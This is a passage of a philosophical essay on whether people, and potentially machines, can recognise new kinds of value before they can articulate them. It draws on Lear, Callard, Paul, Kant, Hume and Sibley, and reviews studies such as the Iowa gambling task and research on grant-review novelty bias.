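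Plenty Coups had followed Crow custom and gone into the wilderness to seek a dream. His dream, as he reported it, foretold that the old life would end but that the Crow would survive if they learned to observe others as the chickadee does. Lear calls his attitude *radical hope*, meaning hope for a future good that those hoping for it don't yet have the concepts to understand.

Hubert Dreyfus, in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear wavers between saying that a way of life has become impossible and saying that it has become unintelligible. The difference matters because people who have only lost the means to live by their old values don't necessarily need new ones. Lear answers in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that the breakdown is in practical intelligibility, which we overlook if we treat the problem as theoretical. An old man on the reservation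 could presumably still explain what a coup had been, but he couldn't use the idea to decide what to do next.

Of the three, Plenty Coups is the most likely to have been concerned with a new value but the least likely to have recognised one, because no example of the new life existed for him to judge. He saw that the old standards would stop applying, and he expected new ones to replace them. His situation was more like Meno's problem than like reading a strange manuscript, and the dream gave him a way to search without a description of what he would find.

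Taylor distinguishes such a hope from wishful thinking by arguing that real courage requires a clear view of one's situation, which he thinks Plenty Coups had. Plenty Coups didn't trust or admire the United States government, but he allied the Crow with it against rival tribes because he judged this the only way to save Crow land. He urged young Crow to attend universities, and led delegations to Washington that helped keep large territories under Crow control. These facts support his political judgement, but they are less direct evidence that he had any grasp of the good to come.

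### Working towards a value one doesn't yet grasp

Plenty Coups acted for the sake of something he couldn't describe. Agnes Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that people do this quite often and reasonably. Her standard example is a student who takes a music class in order to learn to love classical music. The student doesn't love it yet, and can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from it. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

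Callard calls this *aspiration*, the rational process by which we work to care about something new. It is hard to say what the student's reason is. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) quotes the main steps of Callard's argument from her later book. If the student says that she listens because music is valuable in itself, she is claiming a love of music that she doesn't have. If she says that she listens for the grade, she sounds like a classmate who wants only the grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate anything. She doesn't simply have both reasons either, because someone with both would already love music, and it would be strange for her to take a music appreciation class.

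Callard concludes that the student acts on a single reason, which she calls *proleptic*, roughly "anticipating". It reflects both what appeals to the student now, such as the grade or the chocolate, and the person she is trying to become. The student is rational because she knows her appreciation is defective and is trying to improve it. Many philosophers hold that a person has reason to do only what she could arrive at by reasoning soundly from her present desires. Callard denies that proleptic reasons fit this pattern, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has.

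Katsafanas doubts that the music student needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier, and he noticed things to enjoy in it that he had missed. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though they changed along the way. The music student has ordinary reasons too, since music seems worthwhile to her and people she respects love it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* similarly objects that Callard's aspirants have an intellectual respect for what they pursue but no actual desire for it.

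I think Katsafanas's account is enough for runners and music students.

 

He also observes, more importantly for novel value, that all of Callard's aspirants have people to learn from, and that she never considers someone who aspires to a value nobody else holds. A music student can use her teacher's judgment and those of several centuries of listeners to check whether she is hearing more than she did last month. The editor had only her wish to read the manuscript again. If she reread it every week and liked it better each time, she might have been learning to see its merit, or merely getting used to it.

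Rational aspiration also doesn't guarantee that the object is worth the effort. Someone could work just as sincerely, with the same two-faced reason, to appreciate a wine that is expensive but otherwise unremarkable.

L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, is more pessimistic about what anyone can know beforehand. Her starting point is decision theory, which tells an agent to work out, for each act, the probability $p_i$ and the value $v_i$ of every possible outcome, and to choose the act with the highest expected value:

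$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Paul argues that an agent can't assign values to some experiences before having them. She borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she doesn't know what seeing it is like. Paul adds that Mary therefore can't know whether it will delight or frighten her, or how much, and so can't assign it a value. Paul thinks someone deciding whether to have a first child is in the same position, because no other experience is like having one. Having the child may also change what the parent cares about.

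In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes Paul as saying that the decision to have a child can sometimes be rational. She rules out only one way of making it, which is to imagine what parenthood would be like and assign values to the result.

Even this depends on how little the agent knows. Suppose staying in the room is worth 0 to Mary, and for all she knows seeing red is worth anything from −10 to +10, so she can't rank her options. If she could narrow the range to between +1 and +8, she should leave, although she still wouldn't know what red looks like. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that resemblances to familiar experiences often provide such partial knowledge. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, holds that knowing what something is like comes in degrees, so Paul's argument may confuse lacking full knowledge with lacking enough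 knowledge. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, objects that the quality of the experience matters less in such choices than other things, such as achievement.

Callard differs from Paul mainly on timing. For Paul, the value is hidden until the experience reveals it. On Callard's view, as Thomason explains it in *Aspiration*, people who want to become parents spend time with children, read, and imagine, in fits and starts, and the moment of decision is one step in a longer change. This seems truer to how most people come to value things, but it works best when they have something to practise on, as would-be parents do when they spend time with children, and a pioneer may have nothing comparable.

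In one respect, Paul's problem doesn't apply to the editor, because she had read the manuscript when she judged it. If Paul is right, no report of hers could have given colleagues who had seen only the scores what she got from reading the manuscript, and she would have done better to have them read it themselves.

### What finding the words changes

The editor's critics eventually described what was good about the inventories, but they may not have described exactly what she had seen. In his essays on human agency, Taylor argued that when a person tries to put into words what matters to her, her sense of it is often confused or half-formed, and the words she settles on partly change it by making it more definite. He didn't think that this makes every description equally good, since people can deceive themselves about what they care about.

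Recognising something implies that it was already there. When we recognise a neighbour in the street, he was our neighbour before we looked. If putting a value into words alters it, then what the critics stated isn't quite what the editor responded to, and we can't say without qualification that she recognised it.

Wood's case suggests a limit to the claim. The name let her understand her experience as a wrong that many women had suffered rather than a personal misfortune, and it probably changed how she felt about it, but it didn't change what the professor had done. If the wrong had begun only when it was named, he would have done nothing wrong in 1974, which is absurd. Similarly, if someone had persuaded Huck that nobody can own a person, his shame might have turned into conviction, but Jim's claim to freedom would have been the same. In both cases articulation changes the person's attitude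 but not its object, so "recognise" is still the right word.

"Worked out" describes the case of Plenty Coups better than "recognised" does. In his review, Taylor describes how the Crow idea of courage had to become "thinner", detached from the coup stick and the battlefield, until it could cover facing an uncertain future clearly. The people who reworked the idea were also changing what a Crow could admire and try to be. They had no existing standard of courage for reservation life to discover, but they weren't free to call anything courage, because the new idea had to make sense of what they had honoured in the old one.

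The inventories could belong with either case. One way to find out is to look at what the editor did before the critics wrote anything. Suppose she marked nine of the forty lists in the margin, and a critic who never saw her marks later explained why some lists succeed and others are padding. If the lists that succeed by his explanation are mostly her nine, he has probably put into words something she was already responding to. If his explanation fits her nine no better than the rest, it may still be excellent, but it describes a value that he and his readers developed.

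### The hunches that lost

All these stories come to us with their endings attached. A sceptic can say that this is why they look like cases of recognition:

1. People often have strong feelings that go against accepted standards and that they can't justify.
2. Later generations celebrate the feelings that agree with the standards they have come to hold, and forget or condemn the others.
3. So the celebrated cases would look just as impressive if such feelings had no tendency to pick out what is good.
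4. So those cases are not evidence that anyone can recognise a value before having the concept for it.

It is easy to find hunches that turned out to be wrong. Huck pitied the owner of Jim's children, and he had no more argument for that pity than for his loyalty to Jim. Arpaly mentions people with liberal opinions who cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Their feelings also conflict with their principles, but nobody credits them with moral insight. Bennett describes a mother whose sympathy for her screaming child tempts her to keep the doctor away, and he refuses to give his own sympathies "a blank cheque". Dreams have a mixed record too. Around 1890 the Ghost Dance, a religious movement inspired by a prophet's vision, spread among the peoples of the Plains with the promise that the buffalo would return.

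Huck is especially poor evidence. Twain finished the novel about twenty years after the Civil War, and Clarke assumes he thought slavery immoral by then. Huck's feelings are ahead of his time because Twain, who knew how things had turned out, wrote them that way.

Counting the hunches that failed only partly solves the problem, because somebody has to decide which ones failed. Bennett notes that nobody can coherently declare the morality he accepts to be bad. Whichever feelings led to our present principles will therefore look to us like insight. Bennett expects that his own morality could improve, through changes he would be glad of afterwards. But being glad afterwards is a weak test, since converts to cruel creeds are often glad too. Paul's point about parents also applies here, because an experience that changes what someone cares about may also change how she judges that experience.

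The best reply begins from Arpaly's distinction between acting well by accident and responding to reasons. A hunch may have been a response to something real or a fluke, whether or not it won. To tell which, we can look for evidence, independent of who won, that the person was responding to the features that make the thing good. For example, we can ask whether the editor would have lost interest if the lists had been in a different order, or whether Huck treated Jim as an equal at other times, when nothing was at stake. Clarke's reading of the novel's ending is damaging because it provides evidence of this kind.

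The sceptic can answer that we still need a standard to say which features make a thing good, and that we will use our own. Sometimes, though, we can use a standard that people already accepted at the time. The Department of Labor already accepted some reasons for resigning as good, and the women in Farley's group had each experienced the same conduct before they shared a name for it. Plenty Coups wanted to save Crow land, which was good by the old Crow standards as much as by any new ones. In these cases the person's judgement passes a test that doesn't depend on the later standard.

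This reply succeeds, but the more firmly we can check a judgement against standards people already held, the less new the value turns out to be. Wood's case passes the test easily, but it involves an old wrong that was newly noticed. If the inventories introduced a wholly new standard, no earlier standard could confirm that the editor was right. Her marginal notes and her consistency could still show that she was responding to something definite in the book. If we recorded her choices before anyone else judged them, we could also see how often others later came to agree with her.

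## How well people recognise new value

Nobody counted the people whose hunches felt like Carmita Wood's or Plenty Coups's and came to nothing. Experimenters can avoid this problem by recording people's choices before anyone knows the outcome, then counting the failures as well as the successes. They can also ask people to choose and to explain in one sitting, and see which they can do first.

### Choosing cards before knowing why

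The best-known attempt is a card game that psychologists call the Iowa gambling task. A player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, and tries to finish with as much play money as possible. Every card in the two high-paying decks wins 100 dollars, and every card in the two low-paying decks wins 50, but some cards also bring a loss. In one of the high-paying decks, the first nine cards bring no loss and the next one costs 1,250 dollars. If every run of ten cards goes like that, the average card in the deck is worth, in dollars,

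$$100 - \frac{1{,}250}{10} = -25.$$

The other high-paying deck is just as bad on average, though its losses are smaller and more frequent. Players gain an average of 25 dollars a card from the low-paying decks.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, paused the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask players everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. They reported that players began to favour the low-paying decks, and sweated more before reaching for a high-paying one, while their answers still gave no sign that they knew which decks were bad. According to *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task*, players usually began to express hunches only around the fiftieth card.

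Bechara and colleagues thought the sweating reflected what Antonio Damasio, a neurologist on the team, calls a *somatic marker*. This is a bodily reaction that steers a person towards a good option or away from a bad one, sometimes without her noticing. If they were right, the editor's wish to reread the manuscript could have been such a reaction, based on more experience than she could report.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said, because people often leave out what they are unsure of when a question is vague. They gave 20 students the same game with a detailed questionnaire. The students rated each deck, predicted its average result, and estimated how much it paid, how often it brought a loss, and how large the losses were. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

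Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, by comparing each choice with the results the player had seen so far. Someone who has taken nine cards from the deck described above has won 900 dollars and lost nothing, so she has good reason to think the deck is excellent. Bechara and colleagues would still have scored her next card from it as a bad choice.

At every pause, most of the students could name one of the two decks that had done best for them, and they named a good deck more reliably than they chose one. Nearly all the students who were choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. Only two students ever chose well and knew which deck they preferred but gave figures that didn't support it. One played at random for most of the game, and the other gave a sensible reason in words instead of numbers. Maia and McClelland add that the original evidence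 that people choose well before they have any hunch was not statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that the students used what they knew. Maia and McClelland accept that a person may be able to report a fact that played no part in her choice. *Performance Under Stress*, a later study of the game, points out that the questionnaire may also have changed how the students played, because anyone who has to rate four decks every ten cards is likely to start thinking about them. The two groups of students did about equally well, which is evidence against such an effect, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest difference.

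Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, without measuring skin conductance or testing patients with brain damage. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin conductance and questioned players every ten cards. They concluded that learning followed what players knew about the decks, not differences in their bodily reactions.

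It isn't clear what the sweating meant. In the original game, the bad decks also had more variable results. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues made the good decks more variable instead. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they still preferred. Bechara and the Damasios answered that sweating might accompany a bad feeling in one version of the game and a good feeling in the other. That is possible, but a player would then need another signal to tell her which feeling it was.

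Researchers were still arguing over these results in 2022, when Chiu, Huang and colleagues reanalysed the students' choices in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*. For now, the game is weak evidence that people can judge well before they can explain their judgement. It may also be a poor test of this, because wins and losses appear as numbers and players have unlimited time. Maia and McClelland think these features encourage explicit reasoning. They accept that in other tasks people do better than their own explanations would predict, and they cite work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explained their choices without mentioning what had apparently caused them.

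### Sensing that there is an answer

A word puzzle gives better evidence. The solver has to find one word that goes with three seemingly unrelated words, as *card* goes with *playing*, *credit* and *report*. In 1990 the psychologist Kenneth Bowers and his colleagues showed people pairs of such triads. Only one triad in each pair had a solution. When people couldn't find it in the time allowed, they had to guess which triad had one, and they guessed correctly more often than expected by chance.

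This experiment tests, on a small scale, the kind of hunch Polanyi described, because the experimenters counted every wrong guess and knew that someone with no intuition would be right half the time. The feeling, like the chemist's hunches, only has to beat chance to be useful.

But people could have this feeling without sensing a solution. The three words in a solvable triad may seem more alike, or be easier to read together. The feeling would then be a response to how related the words are, which usually goes with having a solution because of how the experimenters built the puzzles. Even so, people would be judging correctly before they could justify their judgement, which is all the claim about words requires.

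The puzzle provides less evidence about novelty, because the experimenters chose the answer in advance and every participant already knew the word *card* and what it goes with. An inventory novel might have given the editor the same feeling that its parts belonged together, but the triad studies don't show whether that feeling is still reliable when no one has the concept that would connect the parts.

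### Giving reasons for liking jam

When the editor's colleagues pressed her for a reason she didn't have, they may have changed her preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that explaining a preference can change it. In one study, 49 college students tasted several brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than those who just gave their opinions. A second study compared 243 students' preferences among college courses with expert opinion, after some had analysed their reasons and others had been made to assess every attribute of every course.

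The experts' jam ratings came from the magazine *Consumer Reports*, according to a popular retelling, Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*. It puts the correlation between the experts and the students who gave reasons at only 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and reports that these students preferred the experts' least favourite jam to the experts' favourite. A retelling isn't a good source for a number, but it attributes a plausible explanation to Wilson and Schooler, that students who had to find reasons paid attention to features they wouldn't otherwise have cared about and let those features influence their preferences.

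The editor might have been at similar risk. If she had tried harder to satisfy her colleagues, she would probably have discussed plot, consistency and clean prose, because these were easiest to put into words, and she might have talked herself out of the book.

However, the jam study measures quality by agreement with experts, which is reasonable for jam but makes the study a poor guide to new value. A student might taste the lowest-rated jam and like a bitterness in it that other people will come to like ten years later. By this measure, he would have made the worst possible mistake. An experiment of this design could never count someone as right for departing from an accepted standard. Neither could the card game or the triads, since the experimenters fixed the right answers in advance.

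The students had to give reasons on demand for something they had probably never discussed, without the regular practice that Albers gave his design students, so their results don't show that words harm judgement in general.

### Picking next year's circus acts

Publishers turned down *Harry Potter*, and other experts turned down *Star Wars* and the telephone. Stories like these leave out the ideas that experts were right to reject, so a fair test needs experts' predictions about a whole batch of ideas.

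In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) collected such predictions about circus acts. He and his collaborators gathered more than 150 videos of new acts from around the world. Each of 339 circus professionals watched ten of them and predicted how much audiences would like each act, share it and support it with money. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, the professionals were 177 creators (who devise and perform acts), 120 managers (who decide which acts go into a show) and 42 people who did both. Berg also collected predictions from 150 laypeople, then checked all the predictions against the responses of 13,248 audience members.

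Creators overestimated their own acts but judged other people's more accurately than managers did, particularly when the acts were unusual. Lee (2016), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that managers tended to undervalue novel acts and favour conventional ones. Some of the novel acts failed, but others were among the most successful of all, and creators were better than managers at predicting which ones would succeed. Most of the managers had once been creators themselves, so a lack of talent or experience is unlikely to explain their errors. Laypeople were also more accurate than managers on one of Berg's measures, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

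Berg's explanation is that the two jobs train different habits. A creator spends part of her time looking for unfamiliar combinations that might work, while a manager mostly compares finished ideas with what has worked before. To test this in a laboratory, he randomly assigned people either to think up ideas for new products or to write criteria for judging new products. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas, which Berg had already tested on consumers. The consumers' favourite was also highly novel, and people who had been thinking up ideas were significantly more likely to rank it first.

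This result resembles the editor's situation, since her colleagues relied on their house's list of criteria. But the best idea in the experiment was novel by design, so the result could have arisen because thinking up ideas makes people fonder of novelty, without improving their judgement. If so, the same people would have chosen badly had the novel idea been the worst of the four. The circus study is a better test in this respect because it included novel acts that failed. However, people in that study weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, as they were in the laboratory experiment, so creators and managers may have differed in other ways.

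An expert who uses set criteria can still judge new ideas accurately. Åstebro and Koehler followed 559 product ideas that inventors had submitted to a Canadian advice service. An expert rated each idea on 37 attributes and combined the ratings intuitively into a forecast. The forecasts ranked the ideas accurately by their chances of reaching the market. Perhaps most of these inventions were new ways of doing things that customers already wanted done, in which case a long list of established criteria would work well. Such a list would probably help less with an invention whose appeal none of the criteria covered.

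Berg's acts probably raise the same doubt. When the forecasts were made, his audiences already had most of the tastes they would bring to the videos. An unusual act could delight them by being funny or frightening in an unfamiliar way, which would make it a new instance of an old value. A creator who predicted its success would only have foreseen what audiences would like, as the editor may have done with readers. Berg had no way to identify an act that was good by a standard his audiences didn't share, and he would have scored a favourable forecast for it as an error. Audience members also influence one another, as later sections explain with an experiment on music downloads, so popularity is an imperfect guide even to what people would enjoy without that influence.

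### Reviewers and unfamiliar research

Scientists who assess grant proposals are supposed to look for work that goes beyond what anyone knows. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) persuaded an American medical school to run one of its grant competitions as an experiment. The school invited research ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones, and received 150 proposals. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and gave each one 15 random proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reading them.

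To measure novelty, a professional librarian labelled each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary. A computer could then check how many pairs of those terms had never appeared together in a huge database of published papers. A proposal with 12 terms, for example, contains 66 pairs. The more new pairs a proposal contained, the more novel it was rated.

Highly novel proposals got lower scores. In the 689 reviews for which Boudreau and colleagues had enough information about the applicant and the proposal, the most novel proposal would score about 2.67 points below the least novel one, other things being equal. The margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 3.9 points, but even 1.4 points is large when the average score is 5.7. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

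Hiding the names didn't remove the effect. Anonymity can stop reviewers from favouring well-known applicants, but it can't help them judge an unfamiliar idea. Boudreau and colleagues think experts understand a new proposal through what they already know, and are more likely to misread it the further it departs from that. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The explanation offered is that specialists notice more flaws, which seems right, since an outsider often can't tell that a method won't work.

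A simpler explanation for the novelty penalty is that very novel proposals are worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because they never observed how good the proposals really were, and they doubt that anyone could establish it even after the research was finished. They argue against this explanation on the grounds that novel research should produce more disasters and more triumphs than ordinary research. If reviewers were seeing its true quality, their scores for novel proposals should have varied more, and they didn't. This argument is only suggestive, because reviewers might correctly see that a proposal is a long shot and all give it the same middling score.

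The study therefore shows that reviewers penalise novelty, but it can't show that they are wrong to. Experiments that the Association for Psychological Science attributes to Jennifer Mueller and colleagues give some reason to suspect they are. People overwhelmingly said they valued creativity, but when they were uncertain, a bias against it made them worse at recognising a creative idea. Neither study involved a new standard of value. The medical reviewers had to judge each proposal's likely effect on patients, care or research, and they had presumably long agreed that those things matter.

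### Papers that nobody noticed

Another approach is to look back after a century and see what was missed. Citation researchers call a paper a *sleeping beauty* if other researchers ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22 million papers. Earlier researchers had needed arbitrary rules about how long a paper must be ignored and how many citations it must then receive, but Ke and colleagues replaced those rules with a single score.

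Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper receives $t$ years after publication, and let $t_m$ be the year when it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the paper's first-year citations to that peak, and let $\ell_t$ be the height of the line in year $t$. The *beauty coefficient* adds up how far the paper falls below the line each year:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}}.$$

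The denominator reduces the score of a paper that was already getting citations. If a paper's yearly citations grow steadily, they stay on the line and $B = 0$. If nobody cites a paper for 20 years and then 40 papers cite it in a single year, the line rises by two citations a year and $B = 2 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 19) = 380$. That score would put it among the top 1,000 of the 22 million papers.

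Some scores are far higher. The highest, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on how substances stick to surfaces, which saw no sharp rise in citations until 2002. Citations also rose sharply that year for a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, which introduced an important way of simplifying complex data. Even famous papers can have such a delay. Citations of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 argument that quantum mechanics was incomplete did not rise sharply until 1994.

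Chance doesn't explain late success on this scale. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above about 30. One real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. They also found that scores ranged gradually from very low to very high, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, although the great majority of papers have low scores.

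Many of these papers seem to have gained value after publication, so their late recognition does not prove that the first readers missed a merit. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. For example, a 1977 paper by Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a small social group, and hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used Zachary's group to test a method for finding communities in networks, and others followed them. Like the manuscript that other houses imitated, the paper became more valuable because of what people did with it later. An anthropologist who called it unimportant in 1977 would not have overlooked this value, because there were no such methods to test.

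Pearson's paper may be a better example of merit that was there from the start, since his method worked as well in 1901 as it did a century later. But the method would have been laborious to use before there were computers, so his contemporaries could have admired the paper without having reason to cite it. Citations record use, which is not the same as recognition, so the database would not show whether a reader in 1910 saw exactly how good the paper was and told her students.

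Papers that never woke are harder still to assess. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), which draws on earlier work by the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan, reports that the chance that a deeply neglected paper will wake falls rapidly the longer it sleeps. Ke and colleagues also had to leave out nearly 13 million papers that nobody had cited. Most may be obscure for good reason, but some might be as good as Pearson's, and a study of citations can't distinguish these from the rest.

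### The human standard a machine would have to meet

Anyone who claims that machines can't recognise new value implies that people can, and should be able to say how well. The studies of triads and chick sexers are good evidence that people can judge correctly before they can explain their judgements, when a right answer already exists. Creators did better than managers at spotting which unusual acts an existing audience would enjoy. None of these studies tested whether people could pick out things that were good by a standard nobody yet held, by recording all their choices and following what happened to the things they chose. Some editors may be able to do this reliably, but these studies don't establish that.

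A machine also shouldn't have to agree with a human judge more closely than other human judges do. In the grant experiment, differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers accounted for 19%. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* also compares rankings of the 150 proposals by average score and by the score of the reviewer with the closest expertise. A proposal's position differed by about 32 places on average between the two rankings. Disagreeing with one of these reviewers would hardly count against a program on its own, since the reviewers also disagreed with each other.

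The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how well someone recognises new value. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that companies consider more than 3,000 ideas for each commercial success. At that rate, a program that rejected every idea would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would miss every success.

A better comparison would start from the rejected pile. Suppose 1,000 manuscripts fail a publisher's scoring sheet, and ten of them turn out to be the beginning of something that critics later learn to value. An editor may rescue 20 manuscripts, and her choices include two of the ten. Picking at random would find 0.2 on average, so she has done ten times better than chance, even though she was wrong about 18 books and missed eight others. A program that reads the same pile on the same day and also finds two has equalled her, even if it finds a different two. If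 it finds only one, the difference could easily be luck, and it would take many editors and many piles to tell whether editors are better than the program.

The result of a test also depends on which people the program competes against. In the circus study, a program could have beaten the managers and still lost to the creators, or beaten the creators only when they were judging their own acts. Tests of language models need similar care, because the models may have been trained on the later critics' writing. The sceptic about hindsight would still ask who decided which ten manuscripts were good.

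## Judgement without rules, and whether it excludes computation

Many philosophers since the eighteenth century have held that taste follows no rules. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that no computer could search a publisher's rejected manuscripts as well as an editor, however long people trained it. A program has to follow some procedure, whereas an editor can simply read, but ruling out the program takes a further premise about what a computer requires, and the arguments about taste don't supply one.

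### Kant and Hume

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant denied that a judgement of taste is knowledge about an object. He wrote that its basis "cannot be other than subjective" (quoted in Servaña 2026, *Kantian Ontological Æsthetics*). Someone who judges that a plate is round applies a concept, and anyone can check her judgement by measuring the plate. If she judges that a rose is beautiful, she instead feels a pleasure which, on Kant's theory, arises when her imagination and understanding work together freely, with no concept to fix the result. But she is doing more than reporting a liking, because she expects everyone else to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* treats subjectivity and this claim to universality as Kant's two basic conditions for a judgement of taste.

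So nobody can prove by rules that a thing is beautiful. Kant writes that if a play bores him, he will stop his ears even if its author cites all the rules of the famous critics. He would sooner believe that the rules are false, or don't apply here, than let them decide whether the play is beautiful.

Artists can't work from rules either. Kant says in section 46 that genius is the inborn talent that "gives the rule to art". The artist can't explain how she found her ideas or teach anyone else to find similar ones. Nonsense can be original too, so Kant adds that a work of genius must also be exemplary, meaning that others can use it as a standard. No formula contains that standard, so they have to gather it from the finished work. This fits the inventory novel quite well, since the house's new criterion came six years after the book. It also makes the editor's job look hard, because the rule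 that would separate the manuscript from original nonsense didn't exist when she read it.

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume had listed what makes a good judge rather than what makes a good work: sound sense, delicacy of feeling, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He held that the standard of taste is whatever such judges jointly decide. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

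Unlike Kant, Hume thought that art has general rules, which people discover by observing what has pleased readers in many countries and ages. He retold a story from Don Quixote in which a man says his wine tastes of leather and is mocked, until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Citing a rule vindicates a critic as the key vindicated the taster, who had detected the leather without it.

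Hume's account seems to leave more room for computation. Someone who knew which judges were qualified could collect their verdicts and try to build a program that matched them, without knowing what makes a book good. But this helps less with the strange manuscript. The editor's colleagues had read and compared a great many novels, so they were reasonably well qualified by Hume's tests, yet they apparently saw nothing in it. Hume could say that a prejudice in favour of plots disqualified them, but when they read it, nobody had anything like the key in his wine-tasting story to prove them wrong.

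### Why no description makes a vase delicate

Kant's argument depends on his theory of the mind, but in the twentieth century the British philosopher Frank Sibley reached a similar conclusion by looking at how people use words. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can notice that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel is set in a factory town. But it takes taste to notice that the painting is serene or that the novel is tightly knit. Sibley asks whether facts of the first kind can ever be conditions for applying a word like "graceful" or "delicate".

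Many concepts have conditions, some stricter than others. A figure is square if and only if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser. Being good at chess is never enough to make someone intelligent, but it can never count against her being intelligent, and with enough facts of that sort nobody could deny that she is. A contract exists if there was an offer and an acceptance, unless something such as fraud or duress cancels it. Sibley claims that "delicate" doesn't have even these looser kinds of conditions. However fully someone describes the colour, curve and thickness of a vase we haven't seen, we can always wonder whether it is delicate.

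His main evidence is that the same ordinary features go with different aesthetic qualities. Delicate things tend to be pale, slim and light, but so do insipid and anaemic ones. A failed picture in the manner of Degas may have more in common with a successful Degas than either has with a successful Fragonard. The same shade that makes one painting delicate can spoil another.

Sibley allows some exceptions. Ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic word, so a painting that consists only of a couple of bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground can't be garish. Thinner glassware is also usually more delicate. But he insists that the general lack of conditions isn't due to a shortage of words or to complexity. He thinks we couldn't state conditions even if we had a name or a sample for every shade and curve.

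Sibley allows that people can do more than assert their taste to one another. Grace depends on ordinary features, and a good critic can point to the flecks of blue or the way some lines converge until we see what she sees. But her remark about the blue helps us with this picture and is of little use for the next. If Sibley is right, the critics could have written about inventory novels for six years, and helped many readers see what is good about them, without ever putting it into words that would help anyone judge the next manuscript.

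Sibley's claim is about words such as "graceful", whereas the editor's verdict was that the book is good. In *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, which appeared in his collected papers in 2001, Sibley distinguishes aesthetic judgements from purely evaluative verdicts. Still, a novel may be good partly because it is moving or tightly knit. If no ordinary description guarantees that it has either quality, then none guarantees that it is good for those reasons.

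### Patterns that only an insider can see

John McDowell makes a related claim about ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he holds that someone who knows what to do usually knows it "by being a certain kind of person", who sees situations in a distinctive way, rather than by applying universal principles. Particularists give principles little or no role in morality, while generalists think morality depends on them.

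McDowell's reason is that the things we call just, kind or cruel needn't have anything in common that someone could describe without using moral words. Philosophers call a value term *shapeless* if the things it covers share no pattern that can be described in non-evaluative terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. People who share his culture see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and learn to recognise the clothes and the steps without knowing why they count as filial piety or what else would. To extend the term to new cases, she would have to understand what these people care about.

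The Stanford entry distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this idea. The weak version is that no descriptive pattern is part of the *meaning* of "pious", although someone who knew which acts were pious could later discover one, much as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the chicks. The strong version is that there is no pattern to discover. Examples like the dancing son support only the weak version, and the entry adds that reflecting on concepts won't be enough to establish the strong one.

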